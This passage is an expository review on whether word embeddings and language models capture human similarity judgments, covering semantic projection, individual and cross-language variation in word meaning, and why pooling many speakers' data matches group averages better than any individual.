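- **Calibrate the whole procedure.** If the researchers searched for the best layer, every shuffled run should repeat the search, unless they chose the layer on separate items.
- **Use measures with different invariances.** *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends a combination, and researchers should decide beforehand which result would count against their hypothesis.
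- **Compare people with people.** A model's score of .29 is easier to interpret next to the score that two people, or two macaques, reach by the same measure.
- **Intervene.** If a structure is supposed to guide judgments, altering it should alter the judgments in the predicted direction.

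## Word statistics compared with the judgments of groups

The claim about groups is the easiest of the three to test, because psychologists have collected average judgments for thousands of words. Every comparison in this section uses judgments pooled from multiple people, from eight raters in one study to more than 12,000 in another. A high score can therefore support the claim about groups, but not the one about individuals.

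### Overall similarity

Plain word embeddings match pooled judgments moderately well. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) divided all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns among 40 German speakers, who each picked the odd one out in 247 triplets. Distances between the nouns derived from these choices had a rank correlation with distances between word vectors of .53 for word2vec and .51 for fastText, a related method. All 40 nouns came from one cluster of related words, including the German for *body*, *face* and *figure*, so the match can't come from a division into broad categories such as animals and vehicles.

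The researchers deliberately chose nouns that ranged from concrete to abstract. When they removed from the vectors whatever a linear model could predict from concreteness ratings, the correlations fell by about a fifth on average. Removing word frequency, length or similarity of spelling lowered them by at most 7.6%. Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". That conclusion is too strong, because about four-fifths of the correlation remained after they removed concreteness. The two structures must also share something that the researchers did not identify.

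GloVe, another set of word embeddings, had a correlation of .643 with the average ratings of the 67 concepts that Ogg and colleagues used. The correlation was .485 for pairs from different categories and .801 for pairs from the same category, such as *cow* and *goat*, where sharing a category doesn't distinguish one pair from another.

### Semantic projection

A single similarity score ignores the respect in which people compare two things. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but they differ a good deal in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, showed how to get separate scales out of the same word vectors. Subtract the vector for *small* from the vector for *large*, and the result is a direction, s. A word with the vector v then has a position along that direction:

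position = (v · s) / |s|

Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional space, that *small* is at (1, 1) and *large* is at (4, 5). The vector s from *small* to *large* is (3, 4), with length 5. If *mouse* is at (1, 2), *horse* at (4, 3) and *tiger* at (0, 6), their positions along s are 2.2, 4.8 and 4.8. The horse and the tiger rank as equally large, even though the horse's vector is closer to the mouse's (3.2 away) than to the tiger's (5 away). A second line, from *safe* to *dangerous*, could separate the horse from the tiger.

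To make the direction more reliable, Grand and colleagues averaged the nine differences between *large*, *big* and *huge* and their opposites *small*, *little* and *tiny*. The researcher only has to choose the opposites, and the method uses no human ratings.

They tested it on 52 combinations of nine categories and 17 features, such as animals by size and sports by danger. Most categories had 50 items, and 25 people rated the items in each combination. The vectors came from GloVe, trained on 42 billion words of web text. The median correlation between a word's position and its average rating was .47, and the middle half of the correlations ran from .21 to .65. For two items from the same category, the method typically matched the raters' order 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

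Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings typically correlated at .94. Adjusting for this disagreement raises the median correlation only to .52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation that a perfect method could capture.

Results also varied widely around the median. The method ordered first names by gender almost perfectly (.94), but it failed for cities by cost (−.15) and for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors (−.12). Results were significant for 32 of the 52 combinations. The method worked for danger and gender in every category tested, but for intelligence only in some.

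To test whether the successes came from a few obvious cases, such as *whale* often appearing near *big*, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 successful combinations. The median correlation fell from .61 to .47, but the raters' agreement also fell, and the two declines did not differ significantly. Using only one end of the scale, such as the *large* words without the *small* ones, gave a median correlation of just .06, so the information about size lies in the contrast between the two ends, not in closeness to *big*.

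Grand and colleagues suggest that the failures may occur because people describe some features in too many different ways or seldom write about them. The second explanation fits reporting bias, since few writers would mention that an accountant works indoors.

### What each source of data captures

Researchers can build word vectors from behaviour as well as from text, for example from free associations, in which people name the first words that a cue brings to mind. In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) compared ten sets of vectors from text, ten from behaviour and six from brain recordings or eye movements. By RSA, pairs of text sets correlated at .41 on average, pairs of behaviour sets at .22, and pairs of one text set and one behaviour set at .20.

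The last two figures are almost the same, so on average a text set resembled a behaviour set about as closely as two behaviour sets resembled each other. This result depends as much on the behaviour sets as on the text sets, because the behaviour sets came from tasks as different as free association, rating how strongly a word involves each sense, and picking the odd picture out. The sets still clustered by source. When each behaviour set was matched with the three sets most similar to it, 93% of the matches were also behaviour sets.

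To find out what the sets contain, Hussain and colleagues assembled psychNorms, a collection of 292 word norms. A norm is a measurement for each word in a list, usually an average over many people, such as how pleasant the word is or how early in life people learn it. For each set and each norm, they fitted a weighted sum of the vector's entries to the norm for some of the words, then used it to predict the norm for the rest. The median R², or share of the variation predicted, was .38 for the text sets and .22 for the behaviour sets. The brain sets predicted almost nothing, though they covered far fewer words.

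The table shows where text and behaviour differed. The middle column compares the best text set with the best behaviour set. For the last column, the researchers ran a fairer test on identical words, combining a text set with either a behaviour set or a second text set.

| Norm | Best text minus best behaviour (R²) | Text + behaviour minus text + text (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | +.27 | −.04 |
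| Familiarity | +.19 | −.04 |
| Recognizing a written word | +.18 | −.06 |
| Dominance (how far one can control the thing) | −.15 | +.08 |
| Motor (involvement of bodily action) | −.09 | +.03 |
| Arousal (intensity of emotion) | −.08 | +.07 |
| Goals and needs | −.08 | +.04 |
| Valence (pleasantness) | −.07 | +.05 |

Text did better on norms that depend on how often people meet a word, and behaviour added information about feeling, action and purpose. In the fairer test, behaviour also added a little information about social and moral matters (+.03). These gains are small, but the behaviour sets came from far less data. The largest collection of free associations has about 3.6 million responses, compared with billions of words of text.

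Some of this advantage may come from the similar tasks rather than from anything missing in text. Unlike a writer, someone who gives an association to *funeral* and someone who rates its pleasantness are both reacting to an isolated word in a psychology experiment. None of the ten text sets came from a large language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better model could find more in the same kind of data.

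### Language models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to predict language can form human-like representations of concepts (*Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*). They used definitions rather than single words because a word such as *bat* can be ambiguous. They showed LLaMA3-70B, a large language model, some definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new definition without its word. They took the activations just before the model supplied the missing word as its representation of the concept. With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the right word 89% of the time for objects from the THINGS collection.

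Xu and colleagues then compared these representations with human data, including the ratings from the 52 combinations in the semantic projection study.

| Test | Word embeddings | LLaMA3-70B | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 ratings (rank correlation) | .46 | .78 | not given |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices (chance is 33%) | 48.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| Sorting THINGS objects into categories | 77.9% | 92.3% | not given |
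| 52 feature scales (median correlation) | .47 | .82 | .95 |

On the odd-one-out task, the language model covers 87% of the gap between chance and the ceiling, compared with 43% for the embeddings. The language model also did well on SimLex-999, where older models were weak. On the feature scales, 48 of its 52 correlations were above .5, compared with 25 for semantic projection. Many of the earlier failures therefore resulted from using a simple method and are not evidence that text lacks the information.

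The comparison favours the language model, because it was given definitions, which often state what kind of thing the object is, and the embeddings were not. LLaMA3-70B was also trained on several hundred times as much text as GloVe. But Xu and colleagues used a base model, which is trained only to predict text, so its scores can't be due to later training on human feedback.

Later training seems to raise alignment. Studdiford and colleagues examined which properties of 77 models predicted a human-like arrangement of 128 objects. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers. Models with wider layers were also more aligned. The number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) correlated with alignment at .45, but did not reliably predict it once the researchers controlled for the other properties. The main findings also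 held for 213 emotion words.

It is unclear whether instruction tuning changes what a model represents or just how well it answers. Studdiford and colleagues studied the models' replies, not their activations, and a base model may reply badly to a question even if its activations are well organized. They also had no control over how the models were made, so their results are correlational.

More capable models were not always more human-like. GPT-5.4 had a lower alignment score than some open models that did much worse on standard benchmarks, and fastText scored high for such a small model. Ogg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to rate pairs of words. GPT-5-mini came closest to the human average, at .776, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at .765. The larger GPT-5.2 scored .706, and GPT-3.5 scored .456, below GloVe's .643. Simple word statistics thus capture much of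 the structure in the group's judgments.

The best of these scores are close to what a second group of people would achieve. GPT-5-mini's ratings of words correlated at .749 with the distances derived from people's odd-one-out choices about pictures, slightly above the .73 for human ratings of the same words. One remaining difference was in comparisons across categories. People rated *eye*, *ear* and *finger* as fairly similar to most animals, presumably because animals have such parts, but most models rated these pairs as nearly unrelated.

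### Features of sense and movement

One might expect models trained only on text to do worst on what people learn through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 4,442 concepts. ("Grounding" is the connection of words to perception and action.) The average human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 raters) and the Lancaster norms (about 3,500 raters). The Lancaster raters judged how strongly people experience a concept through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body.

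The researchers compared whole patterns of ratings as well as single ratings. For example, pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in appearance and taste. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the models' patterns most resembled human patterns for features unrelated to the senses or movement, less for sensory features, and least for motor features.

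GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both images and language, matched human judgments more closely than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on language alone. This is weak evidence for the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. In Studdiford and colleagues' larger sample of models, training on images made no difference by itself, and was associated with slightly lower alignment after adjusting for other properties. However, the sample included few models trained on images, and the study tested the overall similarity of objects, which may barely reflect a gap in one of the senses.

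Text conveys some properties that people can perceive and misses some that they can't. For example, semantic projection recovered the sizes of animals but not the cost of cities. Colour seems to be the hardest sensory feature to recover from text. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices from LLaMA3-70B's activations, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape.

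### Too much reading

Some psychologists object that these models are implausible accounts of the human mind. They argue that if a model needs far more text than anyone could read to match people, people can't have acquired the same structure in the same way. Wingfield and Connell estimated in 2022 that an adult English speaker has encountered between 200 million words, for a 20-year-old who rarely reads, and 2 billion, for an avid reader over 60. GloVe was trained on 42 billion words, at least 20 times as many, and LLaMA3-70B on more than 15 trillion word pieces, thousands of times as many as any person encounters.

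The match also holds with less text. Wingfield and Connell found that word2vec and simple counting models still did well on similarity judgments when trained on no more text than a person could encounter. Language models trained on only 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child experiences, also do well on similarity, although researchers have tested them on few other tasks.

The strength of the objection also depends on the claim. It is a serious problem for the view that language shapes minds, because that view requires a learner with one person's experience. The pooling account doesn't, since a record of many people should contain more than any one of them has read.

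Experience and text may also each make up for a shortage of the other. Shahmohammadi and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding visual information improved word embeddings trained on a very small corpus but made little difference to those trained on a very large one. They tested only similarity and relatedness, so the finding may not extend to features such as colour or movement.

### Whether similarity is enough

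Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, accept that text models are fairly successful at word similarity. They object that similarity is a small part of meaning. Someone could know exactly how similar goats are to sheep and cows and still be unable to pick out a goat in a field. Lake and Murphy list five things that a theory of word meaning must explain:

- describing what one sees, or understanding such a description ("That knife is in the wrong place");
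- choosing words to express a desire, goal or plan;
- responding properly to instructions;
- producing and understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog";
- changing one's beliefs because of what someone says.

They also found errors in similarity itself. In BERT, an early language model, the nearest neighbours of *dog* were generally sensible, but *horse* (.42) was closer than *puppy* (.37).

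Part of the objection is now weaker. Semantic projection and the norm studies show that word vectors contain more than overall similarity, including graded information about size, danger and pleasantness. Lake and Murphy also tested BERT and GPT-2, and later language models routinely follow instructions and interpret new phrases. But the evidence that they can do this comes from observing their behavior. A correlation of .78 on SimLex-999 would give no reason to expect those abilities, and fastText scores well on similarity but can't follow instructions.

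For the question of pooling, the objection matters less, because the pooling account is about similarity structure in the first place.

### From the average to the individual

Ogg and colleagues' data show that a model can match a group's average ratings more closely than it matches the ratings of any one member. The ratings of any two of their eight participants correlated between .363 and .654, with a median of .504. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated more strongly than that with the group average, at .776. But when the researchers compared single runs of the models with single people, the best match was .649, between a run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one participant. Many models were about as close to a given person as another person was, but none was close enough to stand in for that person. The study had only eight participants, so a better match might exist among people the researchers did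 not test.

The models also did not vary as people do. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 24 times, giving it a different name each time, such as "Ms. Olson". They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters give identical ratings. It was .49 for the people and about .95 for the runs of GPT-5-mini. GPT-3.5's runs disagreed more, at about .58 to .71, but their average was also further from the human average. No model both matched the group closely and varied as its members did.

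## How far speakers and languages differ in word meaning

Ogg and colleagues' eight raters are too few to show how many ways people understand a word. Their moderate agreement could come from inattention as easily as from real differences in meaning.

### Counting the variants of a word

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals or ten politicians. Each person got one target word, such as *finch*, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for each pair of the other nine animals. Each question appeared twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

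People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but they agreed with each other much less. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between people at 50% and say that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree, which can't be literally true. Two people would agree on a two-way question half the time even if everyone tossed a coin, and 68% of the time if 80% of people favoured one answer (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). The lowest figure for any word, 33%, is lower than a plain rate of agreement could be. The estimate of the number of variants doesn't depend on these figures.

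To make that estimate, the researchers sorted the people who had judged the same word into groups with similar answers. Their method, called a Chinese restaurant process, doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It balances simplicity against fit. Before looking at any answers, it gives a particular division of n people into groups of sizes x_1, …, x_k the probability

(x_1 − 1)! × … × (x_k − 1)! / n!

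With four people, that is 1/4 for a single group and 1/24 for four groups of one. Fit is calculated on the assumption that two members of a group agree about as often as one person gives the same answer when asked twice, which is 88% of the time. Inconsistent answers alone should therefore not create extra groups.

The method is only mildly biased toward few groups. Without any answers, its formula predicts about five groups among 100 people, but 36 answers from each person should normally outweigh this. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes people fall into groups. If they differed only by degree, it would still divide them into groups and count each group as a variant.

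A sample also misses rare variants. Marti and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula with which ecologists estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. In its basic form, it adds the following to the number of groups in the sample:

((n − 1)/n) × f_1² / (2 f_2)

Here f_1 is the number of groups with one member and f_2 is the number with two. If 100 people formed ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the estimate would be 10 + .99 × 16/4, or about 14.

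The samples contained 5 to 13 groups for the animal words and 9 to 19 for the politicians. After correction for missed variants, the estimates ranged from about 5 to 50. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

How often two people differ depends on how common each variant is, as well as on the number of variants. With ten equally common variants, two people would share one 10% of the time, but if 80% of people had the same variant, they would share one at least 64% of the time. Marti and colleagues estimated the chance that two people share a concept at 14% to 70% for the animals, depending on the word, and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

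Participants were largely unaware of this variation. They typically expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true share was near zero or near 80%. They raised their estimates only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

A second experiment tested features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The same clustering method found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They also agreed that Donald Trump is rich and disagreed about whether he is interesting.

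These may not be differences in the meaning of *seal* or *Trump*. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood the adjectives differently. Two people could also mean the same man by *Trump* but have different opinions of him. This matters less for the question of pooling, because a difference of opinion is still a difference in internal representation and will affect what people write.

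### Differences between people and differences in answering

More than half of the people asked thought a seal was more similar to a penguin than to a whale. They may have been thinking of where seals live, and the others of what kind of animal a seal is. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) tested whether such choices reflect knowledge of seals in particular or a general habit of comparing things by kind or by setting. They gave 80 people questions about animals and artifacts in which one option matched in kind and the other in setting. For example, they asked whether a train is more like a motorcycle, which is also a vehicle, or a platform, which is found in the same place.

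People who favoured kind for animals also tended to favour it for artifacts, with a correlation of .33. A general habit therefore explains some of the variation, but only 11% of it. The habit may lie in how people organize their knowledge or in how they interpret the word "similar". Duan and Lupyan mention that small changes in instructions can shift people from one type of similarity to the other, which supports the second explanation.

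They also looked for effects outside similarity judgments, using a guessing game. One person wrote three cues for a word, such as "Nile", "reptile" and "river" for *crocodile*, and another tried to guess it. Pairs whose habits were more alike guessed correctly more often. The effect was only just significant, and it depended on both partners having a fairly strong preference for kind. The result is some evidence that the differences affect communication, but it doesn't show a large effect.

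If a person's answers reflect stable knowledge, they should carry over to a different task. Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Local but not global graph theoretic measures of semantic networks generalize across tasks*. In each of four experiments, 70 students rated all 190 pairs of 20 words for similarity and did a spatial arrangement task with the same words. The researchers scaled both sets of similarities to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between each student's two similarity matrices. They then measured the distance between each student's ratings and another student's arrangement.

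| Experiment | Distance, same person | Distance, different people | Correlation between tasks, group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word list, 6-point ratings | 4.32 | 4.66 | .86 |
| First word list, 100-point ratings | 4.11 | 4.50 | .85 |
| Second word list, 6-point ratings | 4.32 | 4.79 | .90 |
| Second word list, 100-point ratings | 4.30 | 4.55 | .89 |

In all four experiments, the same person's matrices were closer than those of different people, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. Individual differences are therefore real, at least over the roughly 50 minutes that the two tasks took, but they are small. In the first experiment, a distance of 4.32 over 190 pairs means that a student's two values for the same pair typically differed by .31, compared with .34 for the values of two different students. Some of the difference between a student's own two values arises because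 the tasks use the scale differently, which is unrelated to meaning. The group averages, though, matched closely across tasks.

The last column helps explain why it is much easier to support the claim that word statistics match a group's average than that they match any one person. Averaging over 70 people removes most of the effects of attention and task, along with individual differences.

Robinson and colleagues also treated each matrix as a network in which strong similarities link the words. Some psychologists use the overall shape of these networks, including how tightly words cluster, to explain why some people are more creative than others. The content of a person's network, such as how closely they connect *pot* with *pan*, carried over from one task to the other, but its overall shape did not do so reliably.

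In *Individual Differences in Semantic Network Structure*, Laurino and Wulff (2026) used a larger and more varied sample of 360 people aged 20 to 78. They collected free associations and relatedness judgments for 100 words and built two networks for each person. Measures of the networks' overall shape showed "partial convergence" between the tasks, which Laurino and Wulff attribute to both real differences and effects of the method. Age, gender and education predicted the shape of people's networks, which suggests that the measures contain more than noise. But the conference abstract gives no figure for the convergence, so it may be no stronger than the weak and irregular correlations that Robinson and colleagues found.

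### Borderline cases

Two people with the same concept of happiness might still disagree about a face that is only slightly happy. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate such disagreement from differences in the concepts themselves. One participant used a slider to change one of a cartoon face's eight adjustable features, such as the mouth, to make the face look as happy as possible. The next participant got the altered face and changed another feature. Each chain had 80 such steps. Other chains produced sad faces, or faces whose happiness was as uncertain as possible.

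A new group of 684 people then rated the faces for six emotions. When judging whether a face was positive or negative, two people's ratings differed by an average of .88 for ambiguous faces, .72 for happy faces and .71 for sad faces, so borderline cases do produce more disagreement. But when people rated only how happy a face was, they disagreed more about the clearly happy faces than about the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that people's concepts of happiness differ too.

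The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. People who disagree about how happy a very happy face is may all agree to call it happy. Liu and colleagues argue that the variation isn't just imprecise use of the slider, because people rated the happy faces more uniformly for sadness than for happiness. But when a face is obviously not sad, everyone rates it towards the bottom of the sadness scale, where there is less room to differ. Asking the same people about the same faces twice, as Marti and colleagues did with animals, would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

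### Native language as a source of differences

In Ke and De Deyne's *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* (2024), 83 native speakers of English and 69 of Chinese, all students in Melbourne, judged how strongly 42 English nouns were associated with other words. For each noun, the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were closer to the average for their own language group or for the other. They found at least some evidence of a difference between the groups for all 42 nouns, and strong evidence for 40. For *satire*, one cluster of people, mostly native English speakers, gave high ratings to *comedy* and *funny*. Another cluster, three-quarters of whom were native Chinese speakers, gave higher ratings to *rude* and *cruel*.

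Students with larger English vocabularies were closer to the English average, so part of the difference may reflect how well people had learned the words. Even so, the nouns averaged only 1.83 clusters, and 13 of the 42 had just one. Marti and colleagues found at least five groups for every word, in samples of similar size with less varied speakers. Ke and De Deyne used a different task and clustering method, and they excluded people whose ratings barely correlated with the average, which removed some of the most unusual participants. Still, the contrast makes it safer to say that people differ measurably than to take literally any particular number of variants, such as thirty concepts of a finch in English.

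### Which meanings align across languages

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia.

1. Take a word in one language, such as *beautiful*, and find its nearest neighbours among the words that have translations. In English these include *colourful* (with a similarity of .55), *love* (.53) and *delicate* (.51).
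2. Look up how similar the translations of these neighbours are to the translation of the word. The French figures are .22, .32 and .20.
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities over all the neighbours.
4. Repeat the procedure starting from the other language, and average the two correlations.

Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two bodies of text, to find out what score to expect when the language is the same. The average was only .53.

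Numbers, words for time and words for close relatives aligned best, with scores of .49 to .84. *Food* (.42), *dog* (.37) and *sad* (.32) aligned fairly well by the English standard, while *move* (.14), *branch* (.12) and *feather* (.12) aligned poorly. Concrete words did not align better than abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers and family terms align well because a few dimensions, such as sex and generation, organize the whole domain. That leaves few ways for words such as *mother* and *daughter* to be related.

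These scores track differences in meaning to some extent. They correlated at .33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, and at .29 for Japanese and English. Languages also aligned better if they were related, or if their speakers had similar cultures or lived near each other. The effect of culture remained after the researchers controlled for distance and language history.

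Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete words align better across languages than abstract ones, contrary to Thompson and colleagues. They compared 35 languages using about 10,000 words, and considered the distances between all the words instead of only a word's nearest neighbours. When they divided the words into ten levels of concreteness, the level correlated at .82 with the average alignment. This correlation is high partly because averaging hides the variation among individual words. Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their broader choice of words and distances, so concreteness may matter more for a word's place in the whole vocabulary than for its relations to close neighbours.

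They also sorted the words into ten clusters, such as words for food or religion. Distances within a cluster matched better across languages than distances between clusters. For example, two languages might both have words for food close together but differ in how close those words are to words for family. The correlation between languages was consistently higher within clusters, but only by .038 on average.

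Wikipedias in different languages cover different topics, so their embeddings could differ even if the speakers' concepts did not. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with film subtitles. Lewis and colleagues ran a stronger check with 38,500 English essays that learners with 35 native languages wrote in response to the same 28 prompts. The essays gave the same pattern, with a gap of .058 between the two kinds of distance. Since all the essays were in English, poor translation can't explain the pattern. Essays by writers with the same native language also resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, though less so among the best essays. Learners from one country may also share textbooks and examples, which would make their essays alike for reasons largely unrelated to their native language.

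Both studies fit the pooling account, but they also fit its rivals, since people who live near each other live among similar things and their languages may have influenced how they think. The studies compare texts with other texts, so they do not show whether the speakers themselves would judge similarity differently.

### Different names for the same movements

The psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues collected names and similarity judgments for the same things. In one experiment, people watched clips of a student on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes. Their similarity judgments showed a break where the student's gait changed from walking to running, and speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese all switched to a different word at that point.

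The four languages agree less about finer distinctions among gaits. For *Human locomotion in languages*, Malt and colleagues asked speakers to name 36 instances of movement. The naming patterns the languages shared mostly followed how physically similar the movements looked, but each language also made its own distinctions. In *Do words reveal concepts?*, speakers of the same four languages named movements and judged their similarity. When the researchers combined the four groups, the arrangement of movements based on names converged with the one based on judged similarity. The combined result differed from what any single language's vocabulary suggested.

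The likely explanation is that speakers of all four languages see the movements in much the same way, but each language names only some of the distinctions they see. If so, a difference between two vocabularies is weak evidence of a difference between minds. This is a real example of the problem with Ann's and Ben's colours, where a record of names did not determine the structure behind them. Combining several languages seems to recover more of that structure than using one, which is encouraging for pooling.

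Gaits are a favourable case, however, because everyone can see them and the body constrains how people move. Researchers cannot film an abstract concept such as justice and show it to speakers of four languages. Names may influence judgments more when the things being named provide less structure. Only experiments that teach people new labels can measure that influence directly.

### Whether anyone shares a meaning

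These differences raise an old worry about holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Distributional semantics is holistic in this sense. If *finch* gets its meaning from its relations to *robin*, *whale* and every other word, any change to one word changes the meaning of the rest. No two people have the same vocabulary or associations, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word. Communication would seem impossible if it requires speaker and hearer to attach the same meaning to a word.

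Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, reply that communication requires only similar meanings. They answer Fodor and Lepore's objection to comparing different semantic spaces much as Laakso and Cottrell did, by using the distances between words instead of their positions. They give particular weight to which words are closest to a given word.

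Grindrod and colleagues tested whether a word's nearest neighbours change whenever the language does. They counted which words occur near each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long, then added an Ernest Hemingway story of under 1,500 words and counted again. Stein uses *glass* only twice, and adding the story, which is set in a café, changed its nearest neighbours from *chandeliers*, *prisms* and *brocade* to *saucer*, *waiter* and *table*. But *know*, which Stein uses 1,405 times, kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order, and its similarity to *understand* went from .9523 to .9528.

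A larger test gave a similar result. The researchers trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, then again with 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* added. The common word *can* kept the same ten nearest neighbours, and only the last two swapped places. Some of the nearest neighbours of *atomism* changed; the word appears nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia. Grindrod and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage, because meanings change and a model should reflect that.

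These tests show that a holistic system can absorb new language without changing everywhere. They are less informative about two speakers, because each pair of models shared most of its text, whereas Ann and Ben have heard and read largely different sentences. Thompson and colleagues' comparison of English with itself is closer to their situation, because it used two different bodies of text. The scores averaged .53 and ranged from .98 for *thirty* to 0 for *rustle*. The measure is stricter than a list of neighbours, since it depends on the exact pattern of similarities, but the average still suggests that the relations among words vary a good deal within one language. Models each built from one person's writing are closer still to the case of two speakers.

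Another question is how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that success may be a matter of degree. Someone who says he likes peas and is then served marrowfat peas discovers a difference in meaning that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Alternatively, there may be a threshold, which researchers would have to find by observing when conversations break down. Duan and Lupyan's guessing game is a small step toward finding it, though its players, unlike people in conversation, could not ask each other what they meant.

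## What happens when many speakers are pooled

When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, both bodies of text mixed many writers. Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, instead built a separate word model for each of 500 Reddit users. Each model used only the word counts from that user's comments, which totaled between 3.8 million and 32.3 million words. Johns then estimated how well each word's meaning aligned across users.

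Meanings differed significantly between users. How concrete a word is, how varied its contexts are and how people use it socially explained part of the difference. Some of the rest may have little to do with meaning, since a cyclist will write *chain* near *gears* and a jeweller near *silver*, though both know both uses. A few million words also give only rough counts for an uncommon word, so even two halves of one user's comments wouldn't match perfectly.

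People seem to agree more when they define words. *Mining a Crowdsourced Dictionary to Understand Consistency and Preference in Word Meanings* (Johns, 2019) applied a distributional model to a user-written online dictionary. Meanings were largely consistent across people, even for words outside everyday use, and the community rejected definitions that didn't fit its members' idea of a word. But someone who writes a dictionary entry is trying to state the common meaning, so entries should vary less than ordinary comments.

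Individual differences in usage also help slightly in predicting what a person will write. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) got the best predictions by combining generic word vectors with personal ones, which lowered perplexity by 4.7%. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so this is like narrowing 100 equally likely candidates to about 95. The personal vectors could also identify the author of a text, although an author's favourite topics might be enough for that.

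### A crowd of word models

The closest thing to a direct test of pooling is whether many such models together match human judgments better than one does. In *Grounding Computational Models of Language in the Social Environment*, Johns describes training 500 models, each on the comments of one prolific Reddit user (published in full as *Computing word meanings by aggregating individualized distributional models*, 2023). Johns computed the similarity of each pair of words within each user's model and combined these values across users.

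On every dataset tested, the combined similarities fit the human data better than those of the best single user. Combining a few users gave a large improvement, and combining all of them gave the best fit. Psychologists call this kind of result the wisdom of the crowd. For example, the average of many guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar is often better than most of the guesses.

The pooling account predicts this result. However, the test doesn't compare a user's model with that user's own judgments, which would require the Reddit users to rate the word pairs themselves. If each person's ratings matched the model built from their own comments better than other people's models, word statistics would capture something about individuals as well as the group.

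### The arithmetic of pooling

A simple calculation shows why a combination of speakers can do better than any of its members. Suppose each speaker's similarity structure is the sum of a shared part, common to all speakers, and an individual part, and that the individual parts are uncorrelated with each other and with the shared part. If the shared part accounts for a fifth of the variance in each speaker's structure, any two speakers' structures correlate at .2.

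Averaging n speakers leaves the common part as it was, with a variance of .2. The own parts partly cancel, so their variance shrinks from .8 to .8/n. The average therefore correlates with the common part at

√(.2 / (.2 + .8/n)) = √(.2n / (1 + .2(n − 1)))

A speaker who wasn't in the average correlates with the common part at only √.2, or .45. Multiplying this by the average's own correlation with the common part gives the correlation between the average and the new speaker.

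| Speakers averaged | Correlation with the common part | Correlation with a new speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .45 | .20 |
| 10 | .85 | .38 |
| 100 | .98 | .44 |
| 500 | .996 | .45 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten speakers, which fits Johns's finding that a few users help a great deal. The last column levels off at .45, so even a perfect record of what everyone shares would account for only 20% of the variation in one person's structure.

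The same reasoning applies to Ogg and colleagues' ratings of 67 concepts. Their eight raters correlated with each other at about .5, so the average of the eight should correlate with the common part at .94, and a single rater at .71. GPT-5-mini correlated with the average at .776, which implies a correlation of about .82 with the common part and about .58 with a typical individual. A model can therefore match the group's ratings closely and still miss much of the variation in each individual's ratings, without this indicating a flaw in the model.

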